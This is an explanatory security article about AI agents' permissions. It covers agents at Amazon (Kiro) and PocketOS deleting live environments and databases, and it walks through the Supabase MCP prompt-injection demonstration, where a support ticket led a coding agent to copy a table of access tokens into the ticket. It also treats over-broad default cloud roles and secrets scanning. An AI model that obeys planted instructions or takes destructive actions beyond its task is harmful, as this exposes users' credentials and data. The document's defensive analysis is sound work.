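Amazon's claim that AI was not to blame goes further than its evidence. Amazon is right that a narrower role would have prevented the deletion whatever Kiro chose, and that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment. But it also matters how likely an engineer or an agent is to do so. An ordinary deployment script deletes an environment only if a developer has written that step, and most engineers would hesitate to delete a live system to repair it. An agent can choose any action the role allows, including one that would be sensible in a test environment. Amazon gave no figures on how often engineers and agents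 make this mistake with similar access.

The newspaper relied on anonymous employees, while Amazon has the full records but also makes Kiro and has an interest in defending it. A later episode gives some reason to be careful with Amazon's explanations. Fortune (2026) describes internal documents, seen by CNBC and the Financial Times, that originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". Somebody removed the reference before the meeting the documents were prepared for. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI, and that its cause was unrelated to AI. The deletion may have corrected a mistake, and it does not show what happened in December.

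The same argument followed the PocketOS deletion. Cooper described a "rogue customer AI" that the customer had given a token with full permissions. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and put off the question of the model's responsibility. When Tom's Hardware published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), it had seen no statement from Cursor, which makes the agent, or Anthropic, which makes the model.

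Crane pointed out that PocketOS was already paying for what Crane considered the best model available, so advice to buy a better one would not have helped. The same point applies to the Kiro case. Newer models may delete fewer databases, but an operator can't establish in advance that a particular model never will. An administrator can check a role much more easily, by trying the deletion on a spare volume with the agent's credentials and seeing whether the platform refuses it. The result will be the same for every model that uses those credentials.

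## A database key that bypasses access rules: the Supabase demonstration

The PocketOS agent misused a powerful token without an outsider's involvement. In mid-2025 General Analysis, a company that tests the security of AI systems, showed how an outsider could cause similar misuse by writing a support ticket. The target was a test database on Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases for websites and apps. The database had detailed rules about who could read which records, but the agent in the demonstration used a role that was exempt from them.

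### Rules for each row

Ordinary database permissions mostly apply to whole tables. This is too coarse for a support system, where customers need to read the tickets table but should see only their own tickets. Row-level security lets the database enforce that restriction. A developer attaches a rule, called a policy, to a table, and Postgres checks each row against it before returning or changing it. Supabase's *Row Level Security* compares a policy to an extra WHERE clause, the part of a query that specifies which rows to return. When a customer asks for every ticket, the database adds "where the owner is the person logged in".

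Postgres first checks grants, which determine whether a role can perform an operation on a table. It then applies row security policies to decide which rows the operation covers. A missing grant produces an error, but a policy that excludes every row produces an empty result. If a developer turns on row security and writes no policies, ordinary users see no rows, according to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*. Superusers and roles with the BYPASSRLS attribute skip the policies.

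Some programs need this exemption. Without it, for example, a backup program could silently leave out rows it wasn't allowed to see. Supabase gives the attribute to a built-in role called service_role, meant for servers and scheduled jobs that do their own authorisation checks. A program gets the role by presenting the service_role key. Web pages use a different key, which is safe to publish because the policies still apply to it.

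Suppose Ana and Ben are customers, and the policy lets customers read only their own tickets. The table shows what the same query for all tickets returns with each login.

| Row in the tickets table | Ana's login | Ben's login | service_role key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: late parcel | Returned | Hidden | Returned |
| Ben: charged twice | Hidden | Returned | Returned |
| Ana: wrong size | Returned | Hidden | Returned |

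If the same database had a table of access tokens with row security enabled but no policies, Ana and Ben would get nothing from it, while a query using the service_role key would return every token.

### The support ticket

In the demonstration, customers sent tickets through a web form. According to Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, customers could create only their own tickets and messages, while support employees could read and answer tickets but could not access sensitive tables. A developer used Cursor's agent, connected to the database through Supabase's MCP server. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) quotes General Analysis as explaining that this connection used service_role and so bypassed every access policy.

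The attacker filed a ticket with instructions for the coding agent to read a table called integration_tokens and post the contents as a new message in the ticket. When the developer later asked the agent to list the latest tickets, the attacker's instructions entered the model's context. The agent followed them, and the attacker could then read the tokens by opening the ticket. Judging by the table's name, these were credentials for other services, so the attacker could have gained access to those services too.

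The developer's request needed no more access than a support employee had. If the agent had connected with the support role, the database would have blocked it from reading the tokens, regardless of the ticket's contents.

General Analysis ran the demonstration on a system it had set up itself. Supabase said in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025) that there had been no reported case of a customer losing data this way.

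### Whose authority the agent used

The agent was a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's story. Each step passed the database's checks:

1. The customer filed the ticket with the customer's own authority. The policy allowed customers to create tickets and had nothing to do with what they wrote in them.
2. The agent listed the tickets for the developer, with service_role's authority. The developer was entitled to see them.
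3. The agent read the tokens because the customer's text told it to, but with service_role's authority. The role had permission to read the table, and Postgres skipped the policies.
4. The agent posted the tokens in the ticket, again on the customer's instructions and with service_role's authority. The role could write to any table.
5. The customer read the new message with the customer's own authority, which covered messages in that ticket.

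In the third and fourth steps, the customer chose the action, and it ran with the permissions of the developer's connection. Postgres could check only the role behind each command, so it couldn't treat commands that came from the customer's ticket differently from the developer's own.

Supabase disputes that its MCP server bypasses row-level security. It says the policies remain fully enforced, although the server may run with higher privileges, as it did here. The policies were still on and still applied to Ana and Ben, but the agent's own queries were exempt, so the policies did not restrict them.

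### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three conditions an agent must meet to be open to this kind of theft: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could control, and a means of sending data out. Most earlier attacks of this type relied on users combining several MCP servers. Writing about Supabase three weeks later, Willison points out that its server provided all three conditions by itself, as GitHub's had before it.

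Supabase's September post restates the conditions as a model that interprets instructions, the ability to call tools without supervision, and access to sensitive data. Almost any agent connected to a company database meets all three, so this version is less useful than Willison's, which a developer can use to decide what to remove.

An administrator can keep an agent from reading private data by giving it a role without access to that data. The administrator can also keep the agent from leaking data by denying it write access to anything outsiders can read and blocking its connections to the internet. Permissions help less with untrusted text, because an agent that handles tickets has to read what customers write in the tickets table.

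A support agent has to read untrusted text and usually has to send replies, so the remaining option is to restrict the private data it can access. The rule from Willison and Bista would limit that data to what the ticket's author was already allowed to see. The developer in the demonstration, however, asked for the latest tickets from all customers at once. With several customers' tickets in one context, Ben's text could get the agent to copy Ana's complaint into Ben's ticket, even if the agent had no access to any other table. Handling each ticket in a separate session, with access to only that customer's records, would prevent this.

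### What Supabase changed

Supabase had begun to respond before the demonstration attracted wide attention. A Supabase engineer, gregnr, listed several changes on the discussion site Hacker News in July 2025. The documentation now encouraged read-only access, and the MCP server wrapped query results in a warning to the model not to follow instructions inside them. The company had tested whether the attack still worked on weaker models, such as Claude Haiku 3.5. The published attacks had stopped working, but gregnr stressed that these measures only reduced the risk.

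Read-only mode would have stopped the demonstration as General Analysis ran it. In this mode, the server runs queries as a database user that can't write, so the agent could not have posted the tokens in the ticket. But it could still have read them into the model's context. Supabase gives the example of hidden text that gets an agent to print customers' personal details even in read-only mode. With database writes blocked, whether an attacker receives the data depends on the agent's other tools. A coding agent that can run commands could send the tokens to a website, and an agent with an email tool could email them.

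Project scoping limits the server to one Supabase project. This protects a company's other databases, but it would have made no difference here because the tickets and tokens were in the same database. Supabase also lets developers turn off groups of tools, but this wouldn't have helped much because the agent could use the same query tool to list the tickets and read the tokens.

Supabase also tried using models to filter out dangerous content. By September it had concluded that its warnings and filters reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Tests on weaker models are a reasonable check, but they show only that particular attack wordings failed.

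Human approval could have worked well in this case. Cursor and similar programs normally ask for approval before each tool call, and a developer who had asked for a list of tickets might well notice a query about tokens. Supabase recommends keeping these prompts on but warns that people tire of them and that part of a command may be off-screen.

The strongest recommendation in Supabase's post was to never connect an agent directly to production data. An agent working on a development database with invented customers has nothing valuable to leak. The post's author at first wanted to dispute General Analysis's setup, but then accepted that many people who build apps with AI have only one database, the live one. For companies that run the model themselves, the post also suggested CaMeL, a design in which one model reads the untrusted text and another controls the actions.

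Supabase has since softened its advice about production. In May 2026 it still told developers not to connect the server to production. By October it allowed this when a task required production evidence, with read-only access and other limits, according to a copy of the manual on the website of Snap, the company behind Snapchat. Between those dates, Supabase released ready-made prompts for agents that monitor a customer's project. An unattended agent depends on its permissions much more than one a developer is watching. The manual acknowledges that such an agent can't ask for approval during each run, so it recommends approving only read-only tools in advance.

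### The default settings in 2026

Supabase now hosts the MCP server itself, but read-only mode and project scoping are still optional. The sample configuration in its documentation included both in July 2025, as Willison noted, but a year later the basic configuration on the server's GitHub page included neither. A developer who used that configuration as written and logged in would give the agent read and write access to every project in the organisation they chose. Supabase recommends adding both restrictions and says its dashboard and documentation fill them in, but the address generated in the October copy of the documentation had neither.

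Every group of tools except file storage is also on by default. One tool lets the agent deploy Edge Functions, small programs that run on Supabase's servers. Supabase puts a secret key with service_role's powers in these functions' environment variables. An agent without direct access to the key could therefore deploy a function that uses it. Read-only mode turns this tool off.

The server can now ask for confirmation before it runs destructive SQL, if the developer's program supports such requests. This probably wouldn't catch the attack in the demonstration, which only read one table and added a row to another. Supabase also warns that some programs answer these requests automatically.

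Supabase plans to deprecate the service_role key in early 2027, according to its *Migrating to publishable and secret API keys*. The replacement, called a secret key, is easier to manage because a company can give each program its own key and cancel each one separately. But Supabase's *API keys* explains that secret keys use the same service_role role, so they skip every policy too.

A more useful change affects personal access tokens, which developers can use to connect the MCP server when nobody is there to log in through a browser. Until August 2026, when Supabase began testing narrower tokens, a token could do anything its owner's account could (Supabase, 2026). Since October, developers have been able to limit a token for the MCP server to particular projects and permissions. Supabase enforces these limits on the token itself, whereas the read-only setting is part of a URL in a settings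 file that a coding agent might be able to edit.

In the demonstration, even a narrow access token could not have allowed access to the tickets while blocking access to the stored tokens. Supabase's *Personal Access Tokens* lists a read permission for a project's database but none for individual tables. A developer could instead move the sensitive table to another project. Supabase also offers a second MCP server, for connecting an app's own users, which can apply the existing row-level policies. Those policies would protect the stored tokens unless someone set up the server with a secret key.

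## Broad default service accounts on Google's and Amazon's agent platforms

In the Supabase demonstration, the developer connected the agent using a powerful key. On Google's and Amazon's agent platforms, an agent can get a powerful account by default, without a stored key and without anyone choosing the account's permissions. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described two such accounts in 2026. Palo Alto Networks has an interest in the subject because it sells tools for finding over-privileged agents, but Google's and Amazon's documentation supports its main findings.

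### Credentials from the metadata service

An agent on a cloud platform can use the platform's other services through a workload identity, which is an identity that a program proves through the platform it runs on. This usually works as follows:

1. The customer, or a setup tool, attaches a service account to the agent. Amazon's equivalent is a role.
2. The platform starts the agent on a virtual machine and keeps track of which account belongs to it.
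3. When the agent's code needs a cloud service, it sends a request to the metadata service, at a local address that only programs on that machine can reach.
4. The metadata service returns a temporary credential for the attached account.
5. The code sends the credential to the cloud service, which checks the account's permissions.

The provider's software library normally handles the last three steps and requests a new credential when the old one expires, so the developer writes no login code. The developer also has no long-lived cloud key to paste into a .env file or upload by mistake.

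But the metadata service can't distinguish programs that have a good reason to request credentials from those that don't. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that any code running inside the agent's virtual machine can get the role's credentials this way. The LiteLLM malware did this on Amazon's virtual machines, and a command that the model wrote by following instructions in a stranger's message could do the same.

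Both providers have added small obstacles to credential theft. Google's metadata service rejects requests that lack a particular header. AWS's *RuntimeMetadataConfiguration* describes a setting that makes an agent's machine accept only version 2 metadata requests. On Amazon's ordinary virtual machines, version 2 means that a program must obtain a session token before requesting credentials. These obstacles can stop an attacker who can only make a program open a web address, but not one who can run commands.

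The change also leaves the account's permissions as they were. If the online shop removed its cloud key and attached the same Editor account to the agent, the agent could still delete almost anything in the project. An attacker who controlled the agent could use those permissions through it, without stealing a credential.

### The default service agent on Vertex AI

Vertex AI, now called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in Google's documentation, is Google's platform for building and running AI systems. If a customer deploys an agent there without choosing an identity, the agent uses a service agent, a service account that Google creates and manages so that one of its services can access the customer's resources. All agents in a project that use the default share this account.

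Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes how researchers built an agent with a tool that requested the account's credential from the metadata service and returned it to them. After deploying the agent in a controlled environment, they used the credential to read the contents of every storage bucket (a top-level container for stored files) in the customer's project. OECD's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, dates the disclosure to 31 March.

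The credential also worked on some of Google's own systems. The researchers used it to download private container images, which are packaged copies of the software that runs customers' agents, and to list others they hadn't known about. Ordinary customer accounts could not open the repositories that held these images. The researchers also found deployment files that named a restricted Google storage bucket, but they could not open it with the credential.

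The most serious risk was that an attacker could alter those images to plant code in other customers' agents. Google told Unit 42 that separate controls prevent the service agent from changing production images.

By default, the account also couldn't read anyone's mail or documents, but only because it lacked permission. A Google token carries a list of the services it can be used with, and a call succeeds only if the service is on that list and the account has permission. The default list included Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers couldn't shorten it. If an administrator later granted the account permission, the list wouldn't block access.

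These attacks require an attacker to first deploy a malicious agent or take control of a legitimate one. Unit 42 wrote its own malicious agent, so its work doesn't show how easily an outsider could take over someone else's.

An employee would have an easier route. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* now states that permission to create an agent on this platform implies read access to the project's stored files through the service agent. A developer whom the administrator has deliberately denied access to customer files could therefore read them by deploying an agent. In January, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) reported in *Double Agent* that default configurations on Vertex AI let low-privilege users take on the more powerful roles of service agents.

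If the online shop moved its support agent to this platform and used the default account, it would no longer need the cloud key, one of its four secrets, and the agent could no longer delete stored files. But the agent could read every file in the project, including any database backups, although its job involves only customers' attachments.

The agent also couldn't save those attachments, because the default account can't write to storage. Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* explains how to grant the service agent extra roles in such cases. Every other agent in the project that uses the default would also gain those roles.

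### What Google has changed

Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts its agents use. It also changed the deployment process, so the researchers' original code may no longer work, and recommended that customers replace the default service account with their own. The default role still lets an agent list and read all the project's stored files. According to Google Cloud's list of permissions, the role also lets an agent delete the project's model endpoints, which are the addresses where deployed models receive requests, and read or delete agents' saved memories.

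The larger change is a new type of account called an agent identity, which belongs to a single agent. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* announced its general release for Agent Runtime, the service that runs the agents customers deploy. Customers now have three options:

| Account | Shared between agents? | Permissions at the start | How an agent gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default service agent | Yes | Reading all stored files in the project, among others | Automatically |
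| Agent identity | No | Logging, calling models, and using the agent's own sessions, memories and sandboxes | The customer selects it at deployment |
| Custom service account | Only if the customer reuses it | Whatever the customer grants | The customer creates it and names it at deployment |

Google recommends the agent identity, but an agent still gets the shared service agent unless the customer chooses something else. The change therefore helps customers who read the setup page closely, who were already the most likely to replace the default.

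An agent identity also makes a stolen token less useful. Google ties each token to a certificate held by the agent, and Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* explains that using a token outside the agent's intended environment produces an error. A thief who copied the token to another computer would therefore be unable to use it. Malicious code inside the agent's own environment still could, so the agent's permissions still matter. Customers can turn the protection off with an environment variable, though Google strongly discourages this.

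### The roles made by Amazon's starter toolkit

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's service for running agents. AWS provided a starter toolkit, a command-line program that set up a place for a new agent to run, a store for its conversation memories, a repository for its container image, and a role. Unit 42's *Cracks in the Bedrock* examines the role that the toolkit created when a developer didn't supply one.

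An AWS permission normally specifies actions and the resources they apply to. An asterisk in place of a resource's name matches every resource of that type. The toolkit's role used asterisks in several places where naming the agent's own resource would have been enough.

| What the role covered | What a typical agent would need | What an attacker in control of the agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent's memory store | Its own store | Read other agents' conversations with users, or plant false memories |
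| Every container image in the account | Its own image | Copy the code and files of other agents and unrelated programs |
| Every code interpreter, a sandbox for running code that a model writes | Its own interpreter, if it has one | Run code with the permissions of a more powerful interpreter |
| Every other agent | Nothing, unless it works with other agents | Start an agent that has higher privileges |

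To access a memory store, an attacker also had to know its identifier. Unit 42 used one agent's role to download another agent's image and found the identifier in a file of environment settings inside it. An attacker could use the same method to collect any passwords or keys that a developer had built into an image, so the broad role would expose secrets that had never been in the compromised agent's own environment.

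The last two rows of the table are further examples of the confused deputy. An interpreter has its own role, so when an agent asks it to run code, AWS checks the code's calls against the interpreter's permissions. An agent with very little access of its own could reach a customer database if an interpreter in the account had access to that database.

Isolating user sessions from each other doesn't prevent this. According to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, each session runs in its own small virtual machine, which AWS destroys afterwards. This protects well against an agent that tries to break into a neighbouring machine, but here the agent would send ordinary requests to AWS's services, which would grant them because the role allows them.

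Unit 42 named the problem "Agent God Mode", which somewhat overstates it. The attacker must already control one of the customer's agents, which Unit 42 assumed. The permissions it describes cover agents, their interpreters and container images, but give no direct access to the customer's databases or stored files. For a customer with a single agent and no other images, the wildcard permissions would have added little risk. The risk grows as a company adds agents, especially if one that reads messages from the public shares an AWS account with one that handles payroll.

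### What Amazon has changed

Unit 42 reported the problem on 17 November 2025, and AWS sent its clarifications on 28 January 2026. AWS did not dispute the findings. It told Unit 42 that the roles the toolkit creates automatically do not follow least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". It also added a warning to the documentation that the default roles are for development and testing.

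AWS's *Runtime Permissions* notes at the top of the old toolkit's guide that AWS now recommends a different program, the AgentCore CLI, for new projects. But AWS also tells customers not to use the CLI's generated policies in production, so they still have to write their own.

Developers may start from the sample role in AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime*. It is much narrower than the role Unit 42 examined, with no permissions for code interpreters, other agents or other agents' memories. But it still lets the agent download every container image the account stores in the same region. The old toolkit's guide includes a version of that permission limited to the agent's own repository, but a developer who copies the main sample has to know to make that change.

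### Why the defaults are so broad

A default role has to work the first time, because a new customer whose role is too narrow sees an error within minutes and may give up or ask for help. The customer may never find out that a role is too broad, since everything works. The starter toolkit's guide lists "Instant Setup" as the benefit of creating roles automatically, and AWS explained earlier in 2026 that the broad access was meant to help with rapid prototyping.

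The provider also can't know what an agent will need later. AWS gives this reason for the design of role manager, a feature that creates roles automatically when a customer sets up certain services. AWS (2026) released it on 12 August, several months after the toolkit warning. For a task that AWS can define in advance, such as passing a message to a queue, role manager grants only the permissions needed. For the customer's own code, it attaches a policy called PowerUserAccess, which gives access to AWS's services in general but doesn't allow the code to manage users, roles or account settings.

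Developers often run an agent's tools on Lambda, AWS's service for running small pieces of code, and role manager gives Lambda functions this broad policy. Such a tool could read the secrets in the account's secrets manager and delete the account's databases. AWS advises customers to turn role manager off and narrow its roles before going live, and offers a tool that compares the permissions a role has with those it has used. Role manager is off by default for most accounts, but AWS's *Create roles automatically with role manager* says that it is on for accounts created through AWS's new sign-up process, and that those customers can't turn it off until they activate advanced features. These customers probably also have the least experience writing roles.

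AgentCore can now also get its roles from role manager if the customer has turned the feature on. AWS's note about this doesn't specify the role's permissions, so a customer should check them before relying on the role.

Uncertainty about future needs is a reasonable explanation for the Lambda policy, but not for the asterisks in the toolkit's role. The toolkit created the agent's memory store and image repository, so it could have listed them by name instead. A developer who later wanted two agents to share a memory store could have added that permission.

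A narrow default also seems practical, since Google's agent identity lets an agent run, call models and keep its own memories without being able to read the project's files. Google probably keeps the older default because some existing agents depend on it. If Google removed the permission to read files, those agents could fail, and Google would have trouble telling in advance which ones. This is a good reason to keep existing agents on the older account, but a much weaker reason to give new agents the same one.

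### Who is responsible for a default role

Cloud providers divide security duties with their customers under a model called shared responsibility. For AgentCore, AWS is responsible for the infrastructure, including the separation between virtual machines. Customers are responsible for access controls, the agent's code and its dependencies, and preventing prompt injection. This makes them responsible for an over-broad role even if AWS's own tool generated it.

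Providers have a sensible reason to leave permissions to the customer, since only the customer knows what the agent is for. AWS can't tell whether a support agent should read the payroll files. But a developer who ran the toolkit's setup command had not decided that the agent should read every other agent's memories, and might not have known that a role existed. Developers who don't look for the warning in the documentation get the default role, and only the provider can change what that default allows.

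The customer is less responsible in the Vertex AI case. Google creates the service agent, defines its role and attaches it to the AI agent. The customer can choose another account, but can't edit Google's role to remove the permission to read files. Google was entirely responsible for the access to its private images, because no customer could have granted or withdrawn it.

AWS advises customers to give an agent's role no more privileges than the people who can invoke the agent have. Google's default account breaks that rule whenever someone who can't read the project's files can use an agent that can. A shop's public support agent can't follow the rule literally, because the shop's customers have no cloud permissions and the agent needs some to do its job. The shop would have to decide which files and records each customer may see, since no cloud provider's default role can set those limits.

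## How a review finds exposed secrets

A powerful key in a forgotten file exposed PocketOS, and one could expose the shop even if its support agent has a carefully limited role. In a secrets review, reviewers look for such keys by listing the agent's secrets and searching the places where copies could be. They then test whether the copies they find still work and cancel any that an outsider could have read.

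### Listing the secrets and their copies

Reviewers should begin with the running agent, because its code may mention keys that nobody uses any more and omit others that the hosting platform supplies. On Linux, they can read the variable names from the process's environment file and compare them with the hosting platform's settings page. They need only the names at this stage, and printing the values would create more copies of the secrets. They note beside each name who issued the secret, what it allows, when it expires and which programs use it.

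This list will be incomplete, so reviewers also have to search for secrets they don't know about.

| Where a copy can be | How it gets there | What to search |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A developer writes a key into a file and perhaps deletes it later | Every saved version, on every branch |
| .env and MCP configuration files | The developer follows a tool's setup instructions | Laptops, servers and backups |
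| The agent's settings, notes and instruction files | The agent program saves a command, or a developer pastes in a key | The agent's folders, such as .claude and .cursor |
| Container images and published packages | The build copies the whole project folder, hidden files included | Every version that people can still download |
| Logs and transcripts | A script prints a key, or an error message includes one | Build logs, error reports and saved conversations |
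| Tickets and chat messages | Somebody pastes a key while asking for help | Old messages and attachments |

A reviewer can easily overlook backups. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) warns that automated tools may copy MCP settings files to cloud storage, and that other users of a shared machine can sometimes read the originals.

Instruction files such as CLAUDE.md are also worth checking, because the agent program loads them into the context at the start of every session. Radware's *The New .env*, a study of keys in these files, found that in more than eight out of ten cases a person, not the agent, had typed the key in to get a tool running and then forgotten it.

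A review has to search a project's Git history as well as its current files, because Git keeps every saved version, called a commit. If a developer deletes a key today, yesterday's commit still contains it. GitGuardian tested whether an attacker's agent would look there, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*. Its researchers planted nine credentials in a simulated project, some in old commits and on side branches, and gave the project to a version of the ARTEX agent without a secret scanner. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine using ordinary Git and text-search commands. One was an Amazon key that was added in one commit and removed in the next. The agent began looking for secrets within 13 seconds, even when the researchers asked only for a general security assessment.

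Reviewers should therefore check that their scanner also reads the commit history. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* recommends a scheduled weekly scan, but by default only the first run covers old commits. GitLab says customers must set a variable to make every run cover them.

### Known formats

The most reliable way to detect exposed secrets is to search for the fixed formats that many companies give their keys. GitLab's access tokens, for example, start with "glpat-". A scanner compares each line of text with a list of these formats, and a match on a distinctive prefix followed by the right number of characters is rarely a coincidence.

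Passwords have no such format, because people can choose almost anything. Keys for a company's internal services often lack one too. Scanners try to catch these with looser rules, which produce many false alarms. Help Net Security's *Using AI to reduce false positives in secrets scanners* (2024) describes research in which machine learning removed up to 86% of these false alarms.

### Randomness

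Scanners also look for strings that seem random, since computers generate most keys. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

For each different character in the string, p is the fraction of positions it fills. The scanner multiplies each p by its base-2 logarithm, adds the results and reverses the sign. A string that repeats one letter scores 0, and a string of a given length scores highest when all its characters differ.

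Take an invented 32-character key, q7Zr2KxW9mTb4LqVf8Zd3Hs7KpNx2WgY. Eighteen characters appear once, so p is 1/32 for each, and seven appear twice, so p is 2/32. The logarithms are −5 and −4:

H = 18 × (1/32 × 5) + 7 × (2/32 × 4) = 2.81 + 1.75 = 4.56 bits per character

Now suppose the shop's database password is parcels2026. It has 11 characters, of which nine appear once and the digit 2 appears twice:

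H = 9 × (1/11 × 3.46) + (2/11 × 2.46) = 2.83 + 0.45 = 3.28 bits per character

A scanner that flags anything above 4 bits would report the key and miss the password. Lowering the threshold would cause a different problem, as two more strings show.

| String | What it is | Entropy | Flagged above 4 bits? | Flagged above 3.2 bits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q7Zr2KxW9mTb4LqVf8Zd3Hs7KpNx2WgY | Random key | 4.56 | Yes | Yes |
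| parcels2026 | Database password | 3.28 | No | Yes |
| shipping_address | Column in a database table | 3.33 | No | Yes |
| abcdefghijklmnopqrstuvwxyz | The alphabet | 4.70 | Yes | Yes |

At a threshold of 3.2, the scanner finds the password but also flags a column name that probably appears hundreds of times in the shop's code. The alphabet scores higher than the random key because the formula measures only how evenly a string uses its characters, not their order.

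Short strings also have a lower maximum score. An 11-character string can score at most log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits, so the scanner with the higher threshold would miss even a random password of that length. A string needs at least 16 different characters to reach 4 bits.

The text around a secret can help identify it. A rule that looks for names containing PASSWORD would find DB_ADMIN_PASSWORD=parcels2026 regardless of the password's entropy. But the same password can also appear in a command after an option such as -p, which is a less reliable sign because it has many other meanings.

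### Testing whether a secret still works

Live verification settles many doubtful cases. The scanner uses the suspected key to send the issuing company a harmless request, such as asking which account the key belongs to. If the request succeeds, the string is a secret and somebody needs to revoke it.

A key that fails a test may be dead, or it may work only from certain network addresses. A scanner often can't test a database password because it can't identify or reach the database the password opens. HackerNoobTips' *AI Coding Tools Are Doubling Secret Leak Rates*, a summary of GitGuardian's 2026 report, says that teams that prioritize by verification alone miss 46% of critical secrets. Reviewers should use successful tests to decide what to cancel first, and treat an untestable secret as live until its owner confirms otherwise.

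Outside researchers are less free to test whether a key works, because trying a stranger's key means logging in to the stranger's account. Several of the largest studies of agents' secrets therefore don't establish how many of the exposed secrets worked.

### What scans of agents' files have found

The companies behind these studies sell security products, so they benefit if readers find the totals alarming. Most explain their methods well enough for readers to judge what the totals mean.

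Hush Security searched public GitHub projects for MCP configuration files, which tell an agent program which MCP servers to use and how to log in to them. Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* reports that Hush Security analysed about 82,000 files. In 12% of the places meant for a credential, a developer had hardcoded one, writing its actual value in the file. The rest held things such as a reference to an environment variable, a placeholder or nothing.

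Fifty-five percent of the hardcoded secrets had no format that identified the issuer, so a scanner that relied on known formats would have missed them. More than half of these were tokens for companies' internal MCP servers. Hush judged values without a known format by their names, length, entropy and character patterns, and concluded that very few were harmless identifiers.

Hush calls its figures lower bounds because GitHub's code search covers only each project's default branch, leaves out forks and limits the results of each query. That holds for the number of exposed secrets but not for the 12% share, which could be higher or lower in the files the search missed. Hush didn't test the secrets, and their owners may have cancelled some. But 80% of the secrets with a known expiry policy were of types that never expire by default, and 53% of those with a known scope covered a whole organisation,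 account, workspace or database.

Developers often put secrets in .env files because the instructions tell them to. In *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, Oliveira and Fiser examined 19,402 MCP servers for Trend Micro and found that 9,294 (48%) recommended a .env file. The usual alternative was to write the secret in plain text in a configuration file. They consider both insecure because each gathers several secrets in one file. The .env file is still better, because developers know to keep it out of shared code but often share configuration files on purpose.

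The best test of how much ordinary scanners miss is Apiiro's study of the permissions that Claude Code saves when a developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again". According to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*, 1,379 of the study's 2,539 secrets were in current copies of the settings file, spread across 1,122 files. The rest came from older versions of that file, saved conversations, and a separate settings file that teams share deliberately. More than a third of the 1,379 gave direct access to a database, and 122 were Supabase service_role keys, which bypass every row-level policy.

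Apiiro ran two popular free scanners, Gitleaks and TruffleHog, on the 1,122 files:

| Scanner | Files flagged | Share of the 1,122 |
|---|---|---|
| Gitleaks | 564 | 50% |
| TruffleHog | 643 | 57% |
| At least one of the two | 907 | 81% |

Running both scanners is worthwhile, but together they missed 215 files. The true miss rate is probably higher, because Apiiro could count only the secrets its own search found, and a scanner that flagged one secret in a file may have missed another.

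GitGuardian then counted secrets in the same settings file over a longer period. It found 31,088 different credentials that developers had uploaded between January 2025 and 7 November 2026, according to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026). This is much more than Apiiro found, but the two counts are compatible because Apiiro mostly looked at what was still public in early November, while GitGuardian included files that developers had since removed. GitGuardian also tested the credentials, and 5,343 of them, about 17%, worked when it detected them. Monthly leaks fell from 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October, and GitGuardian doesn't know why.

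Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, argued that developers must have created the exposed files by hand, since the program tells Git to ignore the file when it creates one. GitGuardian checked about 3,000 cases and found every secret inside a rule with the exact form that the permission prompt writes. This is good evidence that Claude Code wrote the rules, but it doesn't establish how the files were uploaded. Apiiro's data helps explain that, since in 539 of 1,105 affected projects, Claude was listed as co-author of a commit that changed the file.

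The same file also ends up in published packages and container images. In April 2026 the security company Lakera scanned about 46,500 npm packages and found the file in 428 of them, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026). Thirty-three copies held working credentials. GitGuardian found 613 secrets from such files in public images on Docker Hub, a site for sharing container images, including one token that appeared in 559 versions of a single image. A team that scans only its code would miss these copies.

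### Secrets that are in no file

A code scan can find no secrets even when an agent has several powerful keys in its environment. If a developer pasted a key into the hosting company's settings page and never saved it elsewhere, the code contains only the variable's name. This is common. Astrix, which sells security for software identities, examined more than 5,200 public MCP server projects and found that 79% of API keys reached the server through environment variables.

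Some storage improvements also hide a secret from scanners but leave it in the environment. Oliveira and Fiser recommend a script that takes each secret from the computer's encrypted store when the MCP server starts, then passes it to the server as an environment variable. The script is worthwhile because it removes the plain-text file, but the server's libraries and child processes can still read the value.

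Microsoft (2026) found that the Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs Anthropic's agent inside automated jobs on GitHub, could expose a job's secrets when the agent read untrusted content on GitHub. GitHub gives these jobs their secrets when they run, so a scan of the project's files may not find them. A file scan also can't show what a program will print, so the study of agent skills planted fake keys and ran each skill.

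Reviewers can partly address this problem by treating every secret in the running environment as a finding, whether or not a scanner reported it. For each secret, they can then ask whether the agent needs it and which of the agent's tools could print it.

Reviewers can also look up the real values and search for them directly, which outside scanners can't do. An exact search finds a password like parcels2026 as easily as a random key. The search program should read the value from a protected place, so that reviewers don't have to type it into a command. An exact search will miss old passwords and copies in a different encoding, such as a password whose symbols were converted for use in a web address, so it works best alongside an ordinary scanner.

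### Cancelling a secret before someone uses it

A leaked secret can keep working after it is found. GitGuardian counted 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025*. When GitGuardian retested secrets in January 2026 that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked. That figure covers only secrets GitGuardian could test, but for those it is strong evidence that many owners never learned of the leak or never acted on it.

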